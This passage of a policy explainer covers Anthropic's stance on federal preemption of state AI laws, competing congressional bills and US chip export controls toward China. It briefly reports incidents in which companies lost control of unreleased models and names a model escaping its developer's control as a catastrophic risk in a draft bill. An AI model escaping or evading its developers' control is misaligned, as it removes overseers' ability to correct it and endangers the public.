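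The task force did win a case. Jung (2026) recounted in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April to stop the Colorado AI Act, and the Justice Department joined two weeks later. The state agreed to pause enforcement the same day, and a court blocked it three days later. But Colorado's act dealt with discrimination by automated systems, a different subject from SB 53, which stayed in force.

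An executive order can't override a state law by itself, so the White House also needed Congress. In a legislative framework published on 20 March, it urged lawmakers to replace the patchwork of state laws with federal rules, as Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) reported.

### The federal bills and Anthropic's own draft

In early June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*, its main provisions were independent safety audits, incident reports, whistleblower protections and a three-year override of state laws on model development. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought it was the best federal framework yet proposed, but harmful on balance because it overrode so much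 state law.

Anthropic responded within a week. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reported that the company wanted Congress to leave state laws in place unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. Anthropic (2026) described such a law in an "Advanced AI Framework", which was much tougher than the July 2025 proposal. The company now wrote that "transparency alone is not sufficient" and that "self-assessment is not enough". Developers would have to hire independent evaluators and publish risk reports at least every six months, and the government should eventually be able to block unsafe models. Preemption would be acceptable only if the federal regime matched or exceeded the framework's strongest measures, and courts should resolve any ambiguity in favor of the states.

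OpenAI was more willing than Anthropic to give up the state laws. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI proposed writing the California, New York and Illinois measures into federal law and then preempting the states. That would hold the rules at roughly the level the states had reached, while Anthropic wanted Congress to exceed that level before preempting them.

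In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress, and it was much weaker than the June framework.

| Subject | Anthropic in July 2025 | Anthropic's June 2026 framework | Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | None | Required; licensing suggested | Required; no licensing |
| Blocking a dangerous model | No such power | Several options | Commerce Department, through a federal court |
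| State laws on frontier AI | States may act if Washington does not | Preempted only by a strong federal law | Preempted |

Under the draft, the government could stop a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and met thresholds close to California's. Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

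The draft bill only partly reflects the June framework, although Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson said it represented the framework's proposals. The framework did list enforcement through the courts as one option, but it also warned that companies would shop around for the most lenient evaluator. The bill would let evaluators certify themselves and take payment from the companies they assess.

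Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July to regulate frontier developers. Both bills would have overridden SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Anthropic's bill would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and it did not let the Commerce Department set safety standards. However, Hashim credited it with better provisions on companies' security and on AI systems that automate AI research.

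He quoted the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thought Anthropic worried more about enforcement against itself than about the government's ability to enforce rules on everyone. That worry is easy to understand after the Pentagon labeled it a supply chain risk. Still, the draft is better evidence for regulatory capture than anything Sacks cited, because it would have limited the government's power over Anthropic while removing the state laws. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

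Senate negotiators were discussing a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that their draft would also have overridden state AI laws. A coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to the senators in September that the government, not the companies, should set binding standards, and that states should remain free to add to them. The coalition also complained that companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. That lack of openness is a serious problem for any system that depends on self-reporting.

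Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of September. In October, Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* (2026) passed on a report from the news outlet Punchbowl that disagreements with Anthropic had put an agreement on hold. If this third-hand account is right, Anthropic helped delay the national standard it had been asking for.

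By early December the mood in Congress had changed, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described three serious proposals: a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, which Obernolte had not yet formally backed; the MONITOR Act, which would require a license to release an advanced model; and the draft SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The White House's Super Intelligence Force also gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, which went well beyond the public reporting that Anthropic had found missing from the Action Plan.

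Congress has still not passed a transparency requirement. Any bill still pending when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

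## Why did Anthropic object to selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China?

Anthropic thought the H20 would give Chinese companies computing power that they badly needed and could not produce themselves. In March it asked the government to restrict the chip, calling the lack of controls a "loophole". The government halted H20 exports in April but reversed its decision in July, according to Becher's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. Days before the Action Plan came out, Nvidia announced that officials had assured it of export licenses. Anthropic's request may have had little to do with the halt, which came during a trade dispute, according to Yicai Global's *US Allows Nvidia to Sell H200 AI Chips to China*.

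### The argument about inference

Developers have long made models more capable by training them with more computing power, energy and data. In the July post, Anthropic pointed out that the newest reasoning models also do better when they use more computing power on each question. The chips used to run a model therefore affect how capable it is, as well as how many people can use it.

Anthropic then argued that memory bandwidth limits inference. Huawei made chips with more raw computing power than the H20, but no Chinese chip matched the H20's bandwidth. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler had also testified that Huawei couldn't make enough chips. Kessler told Congress in June that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Anthropic concluded that H20 sales would make up for a major shortage that China couldn't fix on its own.

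In March, Anthropic had also made a point about reinforcement learning that it left out of the July post. In this method, a model writes many attempts at a problem, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the successful kinds of answer more likely. Writing the attempts is inference, which Anthropic said the H20 excelled at. If so, the chip would help China build better models as well as run existing ones.

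### A worked example

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. For a single user, this sets a ceiling on speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters, uses all of them for every token, and stores each in one byte. The chip must then read 70 gigabytes per token. The table applies the formula to widely published specifications, though some of the figures for Huawei's chip are outside estimates.

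| Chip | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Ceiling for one user (tokens per second) | Raw computing power (trillion 16-bit operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 4.0 | 57 | 148 |
| Nvidia H100 | 3.35 | 48 | 989 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 3.2 | 46 | 780 |

The United States does not allow Nvidia to sell the H100 to China, but the H20 outperforms the H100 by about a fifth. It also outperforms Huawei's best chip of 2025 by a quarter.

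But a busy service handles many users' requests in a batch, reading the weights once for all of them, and then computing power becomes the limit. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion for this model. The H20 could therefore produce at most about 1,060 tokens a second across all users, and it would reach that limit with only 19 users. The H100 could produce about 7,060. Processing a long prompt also depends mostly on computing power, because the chip can work on all the prompt's tokens at once.

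The example also simplifies in the other direction. The chip has to read its stored notes on each user's conversation, and it can't reuse one user's notes for another. The notes grow as a reasoning model writes more, so bandwidth still matters in large batches. Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, which raises the ceiling for every chip.

Anthropic's claim about bandwidth is therefore right for long answers to a few users, but too broad for inference in general. It is also less certain for reinforcement learning, where developers can generate attempts in large batches. The claim about Huawei's production matters more, because a company can split a model across several chips and combine their bandwidth. China could overcome a 20% disadvantage per chip if it had enough chips.

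### Did the Action Plan support controls on the H20?

Anthropic wrote that controls on the H20 were "consistent with the export controls recommended by the Action Plan". The plan never names the chip, and its export control measures mostly concern enforcing existing limits and closing gaps in the rules on chipmaking equipment.

According to Mondaq's *Export Controls and America's AI Action Plan*, the Commerce Department would explore location verification features that could show whether advanced chips had ended up in prohibited countries. It would also work with intelligence agencies to find where smugglers divert chips, and expand its monitoring of how buyers use them in high-risk countries. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls, 'Creative' Enforcement* (2025) noted that the government might make location tracking mandatory. The plan also recommended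 controls on the component subsystems of chipmaking machines, many of which the United States and its allies left unregulated. TrendForce (2025) relayed a criticism that the plan had little detail on how to coordinate these measures with allies.

None of these measures determines which chips China may buy. A location check can detect a smuggled chip, but it wouldn't stop Nvidia from sending H20s to China under a license. The plan's aim of denying adversaries advanced computing power, which Anthropic quoted, gave the company better support, though officials could reply that the H20 wasn't advanced enough to fall under that aim. The word "consistent" is accurate if it means that H20 controls would serve the plan's aim, but a reader could easily think the plan had recommended them.

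The plan's enforcement measures are closer to Anthropic's other March proposals. Anthropic had proposed agreements requiring countries at high risk of smuggling to align their export rules with those of the US, act against smuggling to China, and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military. It also wanted to lower the threshold below which chip orders needed no review, because those orders didn't count toward the caps in the January 2025 rule. The threshold no longer mattered after the administration announced in May that it was scrapping the rule. In July, Anthropic didn't mention the agreements or its request for more enforcement money for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls.

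### The case for selling, and China's response

Nvidia and the administration argued that chip sales would keep China dependent on American technology. Developers who use Nvidia's chips usually write their software for CUDA, the company's programming platform, and moving that software to another maker's chips takes time and money. If Chinese companies keep buying from Nvidia, Huawei has less revenue to improve its own chips. Lutnick said on television in July 2025 that the United States wanted to sell Chinese developers enough to get them addicted to American technology.

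Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, wanted American AI technology to become the global standard. Tom's Hardware's *Trump announces AI Action Plan for the United States* compared this goal to the plan's promotion of AI exports to allies. Nvidia later defended sales to China as good for American jobs and the competitiveness of the US chip industry, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Gains Path to Ship Older H200 AI Chips to China*.

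Anthropic replied in its July post that chip exports would not divert the Chinese Communist Party from its pursuit of self-reliance. It gave no evidence, but the Chinese government's actions soon supported the claim. Caixin Global's *Nvidia Welcomes US Nod to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) reported that in August 2025 the administration asked Nvidia for 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. But Semafor's *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* reported that China balked at the H20 and officials there told companies to avoid it.

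On 8 December 2025, Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell China its H200, with the US government taking 25% of the sales. The H200 has about six times the H20's performance and comes close to the H100, according to Tom's Hardware's *US eases Nvidia export restrictions*. Trump said the decision would protect national security, create jobs and keep America's lead in AI. He did not include Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, as Network World's *US approves Nvidia H200 exports to China* noted. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing H200 export applications case by case instead of presuming it would deny them. The bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced the change and said applicants would have to meet security requirements.

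Chinese officials again limited purchases, telling some companies they would approve H200 orders only in special circumstances, such as university research, according to a report relayed by eNCA's *US allows Nvidia to send advanced AI chips to China with restrictions*. They were also considering a rule that companies buy a certain share of their chips from Nvidia's rivals in China. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported a US official's testimony that Nvidia had sold no H200s there by late February. In July, Kessler said that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

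This is good evidence for Anthropic's view that sales would not make China dependent on American chips. It gives less support to the company's argument that the sales would be dangerous, since Beijing evidently thought it could do without many of the chips Anthropic considered valuable.

US policy would have allowed far larger sales. A House committee report in November showed that BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties by 11 May 2026. That is more than four times Kessler's upper estimate of Huawei's 2025 production. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, which the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military. The approvals don't show how many chips the companies received, and Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping H200s to China (ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions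 needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026)).

### Chinese models and Anthropic's motives

Chinese developers kept making strong models despite the controls. In July 2026 the startup Moonshot surprised Washington with Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivaled those of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). Some US officials considered banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, and critics accused Anthropic of wanting such a ban to protect its business.

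In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban on them. He mainly feared that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or severe repression. In his view, that danger was the same whether or not American businesses used the model. He admitted that a ban would protect American labs from competition, but said "that has never been my goal" (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026). He wanted Washington to keep powerful chips from authoritarian governments, stop industrial-scale distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers), and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

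Amodei also called for action against chip smuggling. According to *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, a critical blog post by Iaso (2026), he argued that without American chips, China's limited chip production would prevent it from building more powerful models than the United States. Kimi K3 weakens any claim that the controls had kept China far behind, but it doesn't disprove Amodei's argument, because matching a rival is easier than overtaking it. Supporters of the controls can answer that China would have progressed faster without them, but smuggling and rented foreign computing power make that very hard to test.

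The charge of commercial motive is harder to dismiss for chips than for open-weight models. Amodei opposed the ban that would have protected Anthropic most directly, which counts in his favor, but chip controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Anthropic also needs a lot of computing power, and Network World reported concern that sales to China could mean higher prices and longer waits for other buyers. Nvidia has an equally obvious interest in selling, so the two companies' motives don't help much in deciding who is right. Amodei's case depends on China's ability to make chips. In a January 2026 essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), he estimated that China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and he expected powerful AI to arrive within that period.

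### The objection to a race

Some people who worry about AI's dangers object to treating it as a race between countries. Anthropic invited this objection in its July post, which warned that H20 sales would squander a chance to "extend American AI dominance". Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he thought Amodei had mostly asserted, rather than shown, that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous. Amodei had not explained how a small advantage in models becomes military domination, or how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. Bauschard also asked why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI that had become powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength.

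Bauschard was responding to Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026, which called for slowing the development of frontier AI. Elon Musk and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman later endorsed it, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Amodei also proposed measures against China that he believed would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", but accepted that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation. These proposals can be compatible, because a larger lead would let American companies slow down without China overtaking them.

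Turning that lead into cooperation would be difficult. The state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Its *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quoted Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, who found it contradictory to seek China's cooperation while trying to restrict it. A hostile reaction from Chinese state media was predictable, but Xiang has a point, because China has less reason to trust a proposal for joint restraint from a country that is trying to hold it back. Bauschard's question about control also remains, since a lead gives developers time to make AI safe but not a method for doing so.

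### Tighter controls in Washington

By late 2026 the debate in Washington had moved toward Anthropic's position. On 16 November BIS restricted remote access to advanced American chips, which Chinese companies had been able to use by renting computing power in other countries. Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that foreign data centers serving companies in countries including China must now identify their end users. The rule also added licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of smuggling. Anthropic had raised the same concern about smuggling through intermediary countries in March 2025.

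The rule came after Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive amid scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions now that remote access was curtailed.

Many in Congress disagreed. Senator Jim Banks got his AI OVERWATCH Act added to the Senate's annual defense bill in July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Nvidia and AMD lobbied the administration to remove or soften the bill's chip provisions, according to Mills's *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (2026). Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed the measures for the first time on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

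Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, described Scott's approval as the last one needed to attach three bills to the defense package:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, limit remote access, and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.
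- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment, and give allies 150 days to align their own controls.

The last two would turn ideas in the Action Plan into law. The ban in the first would not cover the H20, which is far less powerful than a Blackwell chip, so Anthropic would still lack the specific control it requested in 2025. Congress has not yet passed the package.

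### The order against Anthropic's own models

On 12 June 2026 the government used export controls against Anthropic itself, barring foreign nationals from using the company's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Emil Michael was probably referring to this when he said the government had put Anthropic under export controls within two hours. Some critics thought Anthropic had helped bring the ban on itself by warning so often about the dangers of AI. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) cited a Financial Times analysis, which found that about five in every 1,000 words the company and Amodei published in 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and Altman. The analysis does not show that Anthropic's warnings caused the order.

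In March 2025 Anthropic had itself favored "appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights". Such restrictions would stop a developer from transferring the weights to a foreign buyer. The June order went much further by stopping foreigners from using models whose weights stayed with Anthropic. Still, Anthropic had encouraged the government to treat advanced models as technology it might need to keep from other countries, and the company had little control over how officials would apply that idea.

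The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, less than three weeks after imposing it, in a letter from Lutnick to Anthropic. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach "volatile" and warned that it undercut global safety and governance. In *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*, Kahn (2026) thought US AI policy was still a mess.
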